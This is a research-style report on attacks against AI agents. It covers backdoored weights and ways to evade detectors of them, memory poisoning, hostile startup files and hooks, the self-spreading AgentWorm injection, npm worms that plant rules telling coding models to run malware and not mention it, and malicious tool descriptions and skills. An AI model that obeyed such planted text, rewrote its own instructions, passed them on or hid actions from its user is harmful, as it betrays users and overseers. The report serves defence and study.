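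Another method compares how far fine-tuning moved the weights of a suspect model and a clean one. The largest shift was 2.2 times as great in the backdoored 4-billion-parameter model as in its clean counterpart, and about 1.5 times as great in the 8-billion-parameter one. An auditor has to train the clean model with the same recipe as the suspect model. A model-sharing site could do that, but the publisher might misstate the recipe, and nobody has tested how inaccurate the recipe can be before the method fails.

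Standard tests of safety and factual accuracy did not distinguish the backdoored models from the clean ones. The backdoored 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of the clean one on a truthfulness test and higher on a safety test. These tests measure average behaviour, but the backdoor changes behaviour only when its trigger is present, so a buyer who chooses models by their scores would have no reason to reject the backdoored one.

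All of these results come from two sizes of one model family, with one trigger and one malicious command. They show that the attack takes few resources and that several kinds of evidence can reveal it, but they don't give a detection rate for backdoors in general.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Ideally, an auditor would find the trigger without running the suspect model at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, managed this for small models. The method starts from the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted relative, and asks which token that difference affects most. For each token *k*, it computes

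$$
\sigma(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert \Delta W^{M}x[k]\rVert,\qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}
$$

The vector $x[k]$ represents the token as it reaches a given layer of the model, and $\Delta W^{M}$ is the change in one of that layer's weight matrices. The score σ(*k*) is the average size of the results of applying these changes to $x[k]$, so it is large if they strongly affect that token. This score is nearly useless on its own, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever its purpose. The method therefore subtracts the token's mean score across clean fine-tuned models, μ(*k*), and divides by the standard deviation of those scores, *s*(*k*), to get *z*. It repeats this across the early layers and reports the token with the highest *z*.

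Khilar tested a method for identifying the tokens in a backdoor's trigger. It correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, across two kinds of model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 possible tokens. To use the method, an auditor needs the original base model and about half a dozen clean fine-tuned versions of it.

Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method. An attacker can leave the early layers out of the malicious training and fill them with random changes of a normal size, or add the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, so that the model learns the rule while the score stays low. In both cases the method failed every time and the backdoor still worked. None of the models had more than about half a billion parameters, so the method's successes may not carry over to the models that people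 use as agents. The method also discards tokens not made of letters, so it would never report a year such as SilentCall's 2026.

Tanveer's scanner combines evidence from trying unusual tokens as possible triggers, looking for abnormal activity inside the model and searching the output for commands. In a test on 22 model files, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean files. The "backdoored" label therefore produced no false alarms, but the "suspicious" label did not distinguish the remaining backdoored file from the clean ones. Tanveer had used these files while refining the scanner's rules, so it may do worse on new ones.

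Tanveer found that rounding a model's weights during conversion might help defenders. Three of the edited models still produced the attacker's exact text before their weights were rounded to 4 bits each, and none did afterward. The test only imitated the rounding in common conversion tools, and an attacker who expects rounding could train the backdoor to survive it. Rounding also gives no protection when the attacker makes the converted copy.

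### Have attackers used learned backdoors?

Using sources up to August 5, 2026, Matsuoka found no public record of investigators confirming a learned backdoor in a released model. No confirmed case appears to have emerged by early December either. The malicious models Düzgün found in November relied on templates and an attached program.

This is weak evidence that no such backdoors exist. Düzgün's scan covered files and templates, so it could not have found a rule in the weights, and the public test scores that most people rely on did not reveal SilentCall. Confirming a backdoor would also be difficult, because an investigator would have to reproduce the behaviour with a clean template and harness to rule out every other part of the agent. Even then, the model might have picked up the behaviour by accident, and showing that someone planted it would take evidence from the training data or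 the people who handled the model.

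## Poisoned long-term memory

Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false facts or instructions that it will use in later sessions. An attacker may only have to send an email to do this, whereas planting a backdoor in a model's weights requires access to the training data or the model's files. A poisoned note is easy to delete, but it may look like all the other notes.

### Writing and retrieving memories

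*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user and the world, such as the office manager's preference for amounts in euros. Experience memory records past tasks and their outcomes, so the agent can repeat what worked. Procedural memory holds instructions for particular kinds of task. A false entry in procedural memory can do the most damage, because the agent carries it out step by step.

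The simplest way for a harness to retrieve memories is to load all of them at the start of every session. Larger stores usually need a search, which may return a fixed number of entries closest in meaning to the user's request. Some systems have a second model read the stored entries and pick the relevant ones, and others search only when the agent calls a memory tool. In every case, the retrieved text enters the context next to the user's request, usually without a reliable record of where it came from.

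A poisoned memory has to get through three stages before it does any harm:

$$
P(\text{success})=P(\text{written})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{written})\times P(\text{used}\mid\text{retrieved})
$$

Researchers often report only one or two of these factors and use different names for them. Similar attacks can therefore have a reported rate of 98% in one paper and 5% in another.

### Four routes into memory

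Dash and colleagues identify four ways in which agents come to write something down, and outside text can get in through each of them.

The first is an explicit instruction from the user to remember something, which the agent then stores. Because the model receives the user's words and a web page in one stream, it can mistake a similar request on the page for the user's own. In a variant of this attack, a document contains an instruction to save a claim only if the user replies "yes" or "ok", so the user triggers the write by answering an ordinary question.

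Many agents also have a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant or important, so an attacker can plant a memory without giving a command. A network guide might state that staff must re-enter their passwords at a certain address, and the agent saves this as a useful fact about the office. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an email which claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent stores the address, and the next time the user writes to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

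A third route is the summary an agent writes when its context fills up or a session ends. The prompts for this step typically don't require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. An attacker can repeat a claim in several wordings so that the model treats it as important, and can make the document containing it long enough to trigger the summary while the claim is still in the context.

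Finally, some agents write the steps they took in an unfamiliar task into a reusable skill. If a hostile file supplied one of those steps, such as fetching a configuration from the attacker's server, the agent copies it into the skill with the rest. Hermes Agent also revises its skills after using them and treats every step that ran without an error as validated, so later versions can come to depend on the hostile step.

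On all four routes, the harness typically saves whatever the model has chosen to save, with no check in between.

### Two agents with the same model

Dash and colleagues tested these routes on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B with default memory settings. In each of 3,240 cases, the agent first did an ordinary task that exposed it to hostile text. Another model then judged whether the agent's memory store contained the attacker's instruction. If it did, the researchers asked the agent a question on a related subject in a new session and checked whether its response reflected the instruction.

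On average, attacks wrote to memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Of the memories written on each agent, 17% later influenced OpenClaw and 65% later influenced Hermes. The table multiplies the two rates within each class of attack, because the attacks that OpenClaw stored most often were not the ones that influenced it most.

| Attack | Route | OpenClaw: written | then influential | both | Hermes: written | then influential | both |
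|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | Explicit instruction | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for a "yes" | Explicit instruction | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim | Summarising | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | Standing policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
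| Fake record of a past success | Standing policy | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Hostile step in a new skill | Experience to procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
| Average | | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

End to end, the attacks worked about 5% of the time on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. The model was the same, so the gap has to come from the design of the agents. The features that make Hermes better at remembering things for its user also make it easier to poison. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, which matters most for plausible false facts. It stored 64.5% of them, while OpenClaw stored 8.3%. Hermes also starts summarising its memory at only 2,200 characters, and a hostile document can easily be that long. At the start of each session, Hermes copies its stored memory into the opening prompt,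 so a planted note is present whatever the user asks, whereas OpenClaw has to call a search tool before it sees the note.

These percentages don't predict how often an agent in real use would go wrong. Dash and colleagues tested one model, and the follow-up question was always close to the subject of the planted note. For email, Slack and web browsing, they put the hostile text in a labelled block beside the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it with its own tools, and they told the agent to treat the text as untrusted. The comparison between the two designs is more reliable than either rate, because both agents faced the same kinds of attack under the same conditions.

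### What injection filters catch

Many developers already screen incoming text for prompt injection, and Dash and colleagues tested whether four such filters also stop memory poisoning. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as a guard, did best, catching 67.7% of the attacks and flagging 1% of harmless texts. CommandSans caught 52.3% but flagged 45% of harmless texts. PIGuard caught 38.3% with almost no false alarms, and DataFilter caught 23% while flagging more than half of the harmless texts. Retraining on memory attacks raised PIGuard to 47.7% and CommandSans to 61%, but adapting PromptArmor made it slightly worse.

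PromptArmor caught 84.4% of the attacks that relied on visible commands or repetition, but only 42.5% of those that used a false fact, a fake record or a hostile step. A better filter may not close this gap, because the email about a colleague's new address contains nothing suspicious, and only someone who knows the real address can tell that it's false.

Checks made when an entry is written to memory have a similar weakness. According to *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families, existing defences of this kind are much less effective against attacks that go beyond directly corrupting an entry. An attacker can split a rule across several entries that do harm only when the agent retrieves them together, or write an entry that becomes harmful only when a later condition is met.

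### Sleeper memories, stage by stage

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called sleeper memory poisoning, in which hostile text in a document the user gives an assistant causes it to store a false memory about the user. The attacker has no access to the memory store and takes no part in the later conversation where the memory becomes relevant. The study measured separately how often false memories were written, retrieved and used. To develop the attack text, one model wrote it and another criticised the failed attempts, until they had a template that worked with many different false memories.

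The researchers tested six models on 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances. In the other 200, it was meant to make an agent take an action, such as sending files to an outside address. The table shows the results for these 200 when the model controlled its own memory tool. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve.

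| Model | Written | Retrieved for a related request | Used for a related request | Used for an unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 11% |

The two columns on use apply only when the memory is already in the context. In their introduction, Pulipaka and colleagues give 60% to 89% as how often agents retrieved the memories, but in their abstract it is how often agents acted on them after retrieval. The results support the abstract. Agents retrieved the memories 94% to 98% of the time and, after retrieval, used them 60% to 89% of the time for related requests.

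That rate covers only the last stage. Pulipaka and colleagues calculated end-to-end rates for five of the models, using writing rates that differ somewhat from those in the table. For GPT-5.5 and a related request, 79.0% of action memories were written, 98.7% of those were retrieved, and 83.3% of the retrieved memories were used, for an overall rate of 65.0%. Across the five models, the overall rate ranged from 3% to 66% for action memories and from 41% to 74% for false preferences and beliefs. For unrelated requests, it never exceeded 5%.

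The 3% figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted almost entirely at the writing stage. It often told the user that the document contained a planted request, which it would not act on. Only three of 100 action memories got into its store in this calculation, but the agent retrieved and acted on all three. So even if an agent resists new poison well, its owner still has reason to worry about notes already in its memory, perhaps from an earlier model. Part of the resistance also comes from the harness. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in a set-up modelled on OpenAI's own, but less in set-ups modelled on Anthropic's and Google's.

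How an agent searches its memory determines which requests a planted note can affect. In one test, Pulipaka and colleagues mixed the note with 40 to 60 others and retrieved the five closest in meaning to the request. For unrelated requests, planted preferences came up 3% to 6% of the time, but planted instructions for action came up 98% to 99% of the time. The wording of those instructions resembled almost anything a user might ask an agent to do. In another arrangement, which Pulipaka and colleagues attribute to ChatGPT and OpenClaw, every memory is always in the context. Dash and colleagues, however, describe OpenClaw as searching only on request, so its low rate in their benchmark may not hold for every configuration.

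How well warnings in the system prompt worked depended on the wording, the model and the attack. With a simple warning against saving things from outside documents, GPT-5.4 stored 96.8% of the false preferences and beliefs. A longer warning, which the researchers refined automatically, cut this to zero, but the figure rose to 2.6% when they adapted the attack to the defence. With the same longer warning, Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2% under the original attack and 64.6% under the adapted one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, and a warning that works on one model needs to be retested on the next.

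### Were the high success rates realistic?

An earlier attack, MINJA, had even higher success rates. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, assumed that the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent with memory shared by all users. In a hospital example, the attacker asks normal questions about patient A and adds a remark that A's data is now under patient B. The agent follows the remark and stores the question and its reasoning as an example of a finished task. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter versions of the remark, until the memory contains ordinary-looking questions about A whose recorded reasoning leads to B. When someone later asks about A, the agent retrieves these examples, imitates them and may return B's prescriptions. On average, 98.2% of attempts to store such records succeeded, and 76.8% of attacks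 produced the malicious reasoning.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, object that these rates came from largely idealised conditions, especially a nearly empty memory. They repeated the attack on a medical-records agent. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. When they stored six legitimate memories before the attack, including two correct answers about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to about 7% and 0%.

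The objection holds for MINJA's headline rate, but the lower figures are no more general. Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients, and their agent searched its memory by counting differing characters rather than comparing meaning. The memory also held correct answers about the targeted patient, which gave the agent good examples to follow. A new patient who isn't in the memory would not have that protection.

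In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested the same question on a larger scale. They attached five open-source memory systems to an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna and put hostile text into one tool result. The agent then did ordinary tasks in email, travel, banking and Slack, with no further action by the attacker. In the most demanding version, where the memory already held about 48 harmless conversations, the attacker's goal was met in 0% to 5.3% of later tasks, depending on the memory system.

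The same results look much worse when counted by run. With the memory system Memora, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of runs, because each run contained about 22 tasks on average and a small risk per task adds up. This figure matters more than the rate per task to someone who uses an agent every day. With another system, Letta, no attack succeeded after the harmless conversations, although Letta had the highest rate per task without them. A long history does weaken memory poisoning, as Sunil and colleagues argued, mainly because other memories compete for retrieval. How much it helps depends on the memory system, so an owner can't assume that a full memory is safe.

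An attacker can also use a second model to refine the hostile text for each memory system. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this in runs that stayed within one kind of work and started with an empty memory. The share of later tasks affected rose from 15% to 46% with Letta and from 21% to 44% with a system called A-MEM.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how the system condenses its memories. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang and colleagues had agents visit hostile web pages and then do unrelated tasks. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its raw history, about 12% when it stored written reflections and 3% to 15% when it stored refined lessons. This seems to conflict with Hermes, where repeated claims entered memory through summaries in 85% of cases. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues used long commands, much of which a summary drops,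 while Dash and colleagues used short claims written to look like the main point.

A memory manager can make a similar difference when several agents work as a team. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a malicious team member that plants false records of earlier joint work. Selectively processing the team's records before reuse cut the retrieval of poisoned ones from 87–100% to 51–58%, which weakened the attack but did not stop it.

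Two other well-known results depend on conditions that favour the attacker. For agents that search their memory by meaning, Yang and colleagues used a store of 3,000 entries and 300 rounds of exposure to hostile pages, which left about 240 copies of the planted text. Torres and colleagues point out that simple deduplication in the memory system would defeat this attack. In *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), the attacker plants fake records of successful work that recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation. Ten poisoned records among 110 accounted for 23 of the 48 records (48%) that the agent retrieved over 12 requests. But the agent had to run code it found in a document, and that code created the 100 harmless records as well as the poisoned ones, so the attack was not tested against a real user's history. Srivastava and He also did not count how often the agent took the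 shortcuts.

Torres and colleagues tried to avoid such assumptions. Their attacker can only send emails or calendar invitations to a user whose assistant reads the inbox, and has no access to the assistant or its memory. Across five agent designs and four models, about 98% of the hostile messages got into memory and about 60% of the attacks took effect later. They also built a defence that limits what the agent may save and screens each memory when the agent retrieves it. They report that it greatly reduced the attack's success with little harm to ordinary work. Screening at retrieval also covers memories saved before the defence was installed, which screening incoming email would miss.

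### How one note becomes several

A planted note can multiply even if the attacker didn't design it to. When an agent follows the note, the memory system records that session too, and the new record may contain the attacker's instruction in other words. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems. Of the retrievals that contained poison in the refined attack on A-MEM, 50% returned both the original entry and a later one, and 13% returned only later ones. Deleting the original note would have left the agent with working copies. The researchers suggest that several agreeing entries may also make the instruction look like an established rule.

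### Cases outside the laboratory

Memory poisoning works on products that people use. Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 of their attacks by hand on the ordinary web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi stored it in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so these results don't show how often a random attempt would work.

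Dash and colleagues list three real-world incidents, two of which were demonstrations by security researchers. In *Hacking Gemini's memory with prompt injection and delayed tool invocation* (2025), Johann Rehberger got Google's assistant to save false memories by delaying the write until the user's next reply, as in the attack that waits for a "yes". In *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025), Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a malicious web page to poison the memory of an agent built on Amazon Bedrock.

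The third case involved real companies and users. Microsoft's Defender researchers reported in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026) that businesses were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the visitor's own assistant with a prewritten prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but nobody knows how many assistants stored the claim.

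The companies had chosen a kind of memory that models readily accept and use. In experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, commercial claims were among the easiest to plant. Planted product or brand preferences influenced 41.5% of later answers on average, more than any other kind of false memory they tried in conversation. Users are also unlikely to notice, because a recommendation based on a planted preference looks like any other.

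## Startup instructions, settings files and plugins

A poisoned memory often has no effect because the harness never retrieves it, but the harness loads startup files in every session, before the user types anything. The model also usually gives these files more weight than a retrieved note. Some of them contain commands that the computer runs without involving the model.

### What the harness loads, and why the agent trusts it

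OpenClaw's standing instructions are text files in the agent's workspace. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the two most important. One sets out the agent's personality and values, and the other is its operating manual, which includes steps to carry out at the start of each session. OpenClaw copies both into the system prompt, the instructions at the top of the context, without checking whether anyone has changed them. Hermes Agent loads similar files.

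Coding agents also read settings files. In Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, these can contain hooks, which are commands that run when a particular event occurs, such as the start of a session. Developers use hooks for routine jobs like checking software versions. Plugins can add hooks, skills and tools.

| What loads | Text for the model | Code for the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and instruction files | The whole file | None |
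| Hooks in a settings file | In some cases, the command's output | The command, each time the event occurs |
| Skills | A description at the start, the full instructions on use | Any scripts in the skill's folder, when the agent runs them |
| Tools from outside servers | The tools' names and descriptions, and later their results | The program behind each tool |
| Plugins and editor extensions | Any of the above | Any of the above, and the extension's own program |

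The model can't check who wrote a startup file. The file's text arrives where the owner's standing instructions normally go, and the owner wants the agent to follow those. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) points out that most teams treat these files as personal preferences and rarely review changes to them, even though the editor may run their commands automatically and the model treats their text as authoritative.

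A hostile sentence in an instruction file works only if the model follows it. One model may refuse while another complies, and the same model may respond differently on different days. A hook runs its command when its trigger event occurs, without relying on the model to follow an instruction, so safety training and warnings in the prompt offer no protection. The command runs with whatever access the program has. Defenders have to look for both hostile sentences and hostile hooks, because neither blocking commands nor switching to a more cautious model removes both.

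Hooks can also feed text to the model. Claude Code has a hook that runs before the model processes each user message and adds its output to the context, so changing one line in a settings file can give the model new instructions with every message.

An unfamiliar project's settings may take effect after a single click. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon's coding assistant. If a user opened a malicious project and chose to trust it, the assistant could automatically run commands from the project's configuration files.

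### AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get an agent to rewrite its own startup file, obey the new text after a restart and pass it on to other agents. They ran an unmodified version of OpenClaw with five models on an isolated network, with simulated chat channels between the agents. The hostile text reached each agent through a web page, a skill or a direct message from an infected agent. It told the agent to collect information about its computer, waste the computer's resources or fetch further commands from the attacker. They ran 50 trials of each combination of route and instruction on each model, for a total of 2,250.

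In 63% of trials, the agent did all three things required for success: it saved the text in its startup file, carried out the instruction after a restart and later passed the text on during an ordinary conversation.

| Model | Saved in startup file | Carried out after restart | Passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
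| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

The attack route mattered as much as the model. Attacks through skills succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. GLM-5 resisted most attacks through web pages and direct messages, but 90% of those through skills succeeded. The researchers had installed the skill packages in advance, so these trials are probably weak evidence of whether an agent would choose to install a hostile skill.

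Repeated attempts also helped the attacker. Each infected agent could try up to three times to convince a target, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 this raised the success rate from 54% after the first attempt to 78%. An agent that refuses to change its startup file may still agree when asked again.

In another 90 trials, Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times. The hostile text was still in the startup file in all 90 because no agent removed it. The agents carried out the planted instruction after 78% to 90% of restarts on average, depending on the route.

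Some agents spread the infection without carrying out the harmful instruction themselves. Kimi-K2.5 often saved the text and then refused to run the command in it at the next start, but still sent the text to other agents. The owner of such an agent would see no damage on their own machine and have little reason to look for an infection.

The text also travelled through chains of up to five agents. It got through an average of 4.8 agents in a skill, 4.1 through a web page and 3.0 through direct messages. Skills and web pages deliver exact copies, but in direct messages each model rewrote the text, which gradually became vaguer and less commanding. Whether an infection like this would grow or die out in a large population depends partly on how many other agents each agent contacts.

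Real chat channels would probably slow it down. Zhang and colleagues expect lower success rates in real use because the experiment had no people watching who might question a request to change an agent's settings, and its channels carried little other traffic.

### Warnings, command limits and sandboxes

Many OpenClaw users add safety rules to their agent's startup files. Zhang and colleagues took three levels of warning from rules that users had published and tested them on four of the models. Without a warning, an average of 65% of attacks on these models succeeded. General advice to be careful with outside content lowered this to 55%. Adding a rule that outside content is data and not instructions lowered it to 53%, a difference that could be chance. The strongest version also told the agent never to follow instructions in a message, web page or skill to change its startup files, and 37%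 of attacks still succeeded.

The warnings failed mainly because the model read them in the same file as the hostile text. It gave both the same authority, and when they conflicted it tended to follow the attacker's instructions, which were more specific. A warning works best before an attacker changes the file.

The researchers next restricted which shell commands the agents could run. None of the harmful commands ran, but agents still saved the text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, because OpenClaw edits files with a separate tool that the restriction doesn't cover. Counting only completed attacks would give a success rate of zero and hide that the infection was still spreading. A shell restriction also may not stop every version of the attack, because Zhang and colleagues describe the instruction that fetches further commands as needing the shell in one part of their paper and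 not needing it in another.

OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack completely. It confined the agent's tools to a temporary container and discarded any changes when the session ended, so the hostile text never reached the real startup file. This works whether or not the model recognises the attack. The sandbox would also discard useful changes the agent makes to its own instructions.

Few people seem to use the sandbox. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected 104 OpenClaw configuration files from GitHub, of which 82 were distinct and readable. None of the 82 used a sandbox, 3 restricted commands and 51 required callers to log in. A login requirement doesn't help against this attack, because the hostile text arrives in a session that the agent already accepts. Only 14 of the 104 files came from active deployments, and people who publish their configurations may not be typical, so the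 results can't be generalized to OpenClaw's more than 40,000 active installations. They suggest, though, that users find some controls inconvenient. One user, who reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands, relaxed the settings.

The attack also works on Hermes Agent, where an adapted version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans skills before installing them, and its scanner blocked every original version of the attack but let reworded versions through with no warnings. Loading skills only on demand also gave some protection, because the hostile instruction had no effect until a conversation led the agent to open the skill.

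### Attacks on coding agents

In July 2025, an attacker put a destructive instruction into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. According to AWS, the attacker used an access token they had obtained to add code to the project's public repository, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0 of the assistant's extension for the VS Code editor. *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), says the code ran when the extension started and was supposed to call the Q agent. A syntax error made the call fail.

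AWS found no changes to customers' systems and replaced the release with version 1.85.0. But no defence in the editor or the agent had stopped the attack. The case shows that an attacker could deliver a hostile instruction through an official update, but not whether the model would have followed it.

#### MemoryTrap

Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* describes MemoryTrap, a method Cisco researchers found for altering both the text and the commands that Claude Code loads. The attack starts when a user asks Claude Code to set up a stranger's project. The agent offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user agrees. One package's install script replaces the agent's memory files for every project on the computer and adds a hook to the user's global settings. The script also changes the command that starts Claude Code, so that automatic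 memory turns back on even if the user had disabled it.

In Cisco's demonstration, researchers asked the altered agent where to store an API key, a password that programs use. It recommended, without any warning, putting the key in the project's source code, where anyone with access to the repository could read it.

Anthropic responded in Claude Code version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. Claude Code still loads its notes, but they no longer have the same authority as the product's core instructions. The fix doesn't prevent an install script from changing the agent's files. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the computer's user and any script running as that user as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is a common position in computer security, since a program with the user's full access can do much worse than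 edit a memory file. It is harder to apply when the agent suggests the installation and the user only clicks to approve.

#### Mini Shai-Hulud

Attackers used the same weakness on a large scale in May 2026. Mini Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. It spreads mainly through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) dates the worm's first use of coding-agent settings to April 29. On May 11, the worm took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of web development tools. Within 48 hours it had reached 172 packages, according to VentureBeat. Carlsen-Phelan's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* reports that another wave on May 19 affected about 323 packages.

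The TanStack packages had valid certificates of origin because the attacker had taken over the project's own release process. The certificates correctly showed where the packages were built, but not whether they were safe.

When a developer installed one of these packages, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys, including any in saved Claude Code conversations. It then added a hook to the project's Claude Code settings and an automatic task to its VS Code settings. The next time the developer opened the project, the worm ran again, without visible output or a request for permission. It also made the same changes to the settings of other projects it found on the computer.

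Uninstalling the package did not remove the altered settings, because they were in the project folder, not the folder for installed packages. They could also be copied along with the project. Microsoft later found a variant in more than 400 npm packages. It used stolen GitHub credentials to add the same kinds of settings to online repositories, so colleagues could become infected by opening a shared project.

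Mini Shai-Hulud left a foothold in the harness's settings, whereas the Nx malware gave instructions to agents without altering them. The hook did not involve the model. A coding agent was a valuable foothold mainly because developers start it every day.

Other parts of the campaign did target the model. Tenable found that the worm added text to the rules files of tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, instructing the model to run the malware and not mention it. One malicious package also contained requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, which were meant to make AI-based security scanners refuse to read the file. A poorly designed pipeline might then record the file as safe. Tenable recommends treating a refusal as a warning sign.

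Cleaning an infected computer in the wrong order could destroy the user's files. Snyk describes a background service that checked the stolen GitHub token every minute and deleted the user's home directory if the token stopped working. The user therefore had to disable this service, then remove the altered settings, and only then revoke the token. Following Tenable's general advice to replace GitHub tokens immediately after installing an untrusted package could trigger the deletion on a computer with this service.

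By June, the attackers no longer needed anyone to install a package. Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, describes a successor called Hades that used one stolen token to add settings files to every repository the victim could change. The files targeted Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code, and some of their commands ran as soon as a developer opened the project. Hades reached 73 Microsoft repositories that month.

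### Hostile tool descriptions

A plugin can mislead an agent without any malicious code on the user's computer. The model reads the descriptions of the available tools before deciding which to call, so a hostile description can influence the agent even if the agent never uses that tool.

Suppose the office manager from the earlier example adds a currency converter to her assistant. The converter's description includes instructions for converting an amount and a requirement that every request include the customer's name and address. When the assistant next converts an invoice total, it copies these details from the email into its request. The converter returns a correct exchange rate, but its publisher now has the customer's name and address. The office manager would have to read the full description to find the cause, and the program may have shown her only the tool's name.

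Reading a tool's description once may not be enough, because the outside server that supplies it can change it later, just as the server can change its list of tools. The converter could have an honest description on the day the office approves it and a hostile one a month later, under the same name. Comparing the description with a saved copy would reveal the change. Restoring the agent's own files would not remove the problem, because the hostile description would return with the next connection.

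A tool can also exploit access that belongs to another tool. The currency converter has no permission to read the mailbox, but its description is in the same context as the mail tool's, so it can lead the model to search for a confidential message and include the text in a conversion request. Every permission check may pass, because the user has allowed the agent to search the mailbox and to call the converter. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. Matsuoka lists confused deputies among the problems that have occurred in real incidents.

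AgentWorm's skill route worked similarly. A skill has less authority than the agent's operating manual, but this skill's set-up instructions led the agent to edit that manual, which gave the skill's text the manual's higher authority from then on. Reviewing each tool's permissions separately would miss both problems, so the reviewer has to consider what an agent could do with all its tools if one of them were hostile.

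### Malicious skills in public registries

Anyone can publish a skill, and several research groups have tried to count the malicious ones. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills collected from two public registries in January 2026. Pattern searches and a language model flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys, for up to 60 seconds each. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that had done something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

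One actor produced 54.1% of the malicious skills by imitating known brands on a large scale. One skill looked like a calculator but gave an outsider control of the user's computer, and another, for handling email, secretly copied every message to an attacker. The registries removed all 157 malicious skills after Liu and colleagues reported them.

A 60-second test is likely to miss a skill that waits for a trigger. Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed, and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to work. If the same share holds for the rest, they missed about 80 such attacks in total. Another 93.2% of the sample had triggers that did not activate during the test, but the study doesn't establish how many of these were malicious.

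The figure of 157 may also include skills that weren't attacks. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) checked each skill for evidence that its author meant to harm the user, and confirmed only 95, or about 0.1% of the original collection. They considered 34 harmless and the other 28 either risky or too unclear to judge. Liu and colleagues had treated the registries' removals as independent confirmation, but a registry may remove a reported skill as a precaution.

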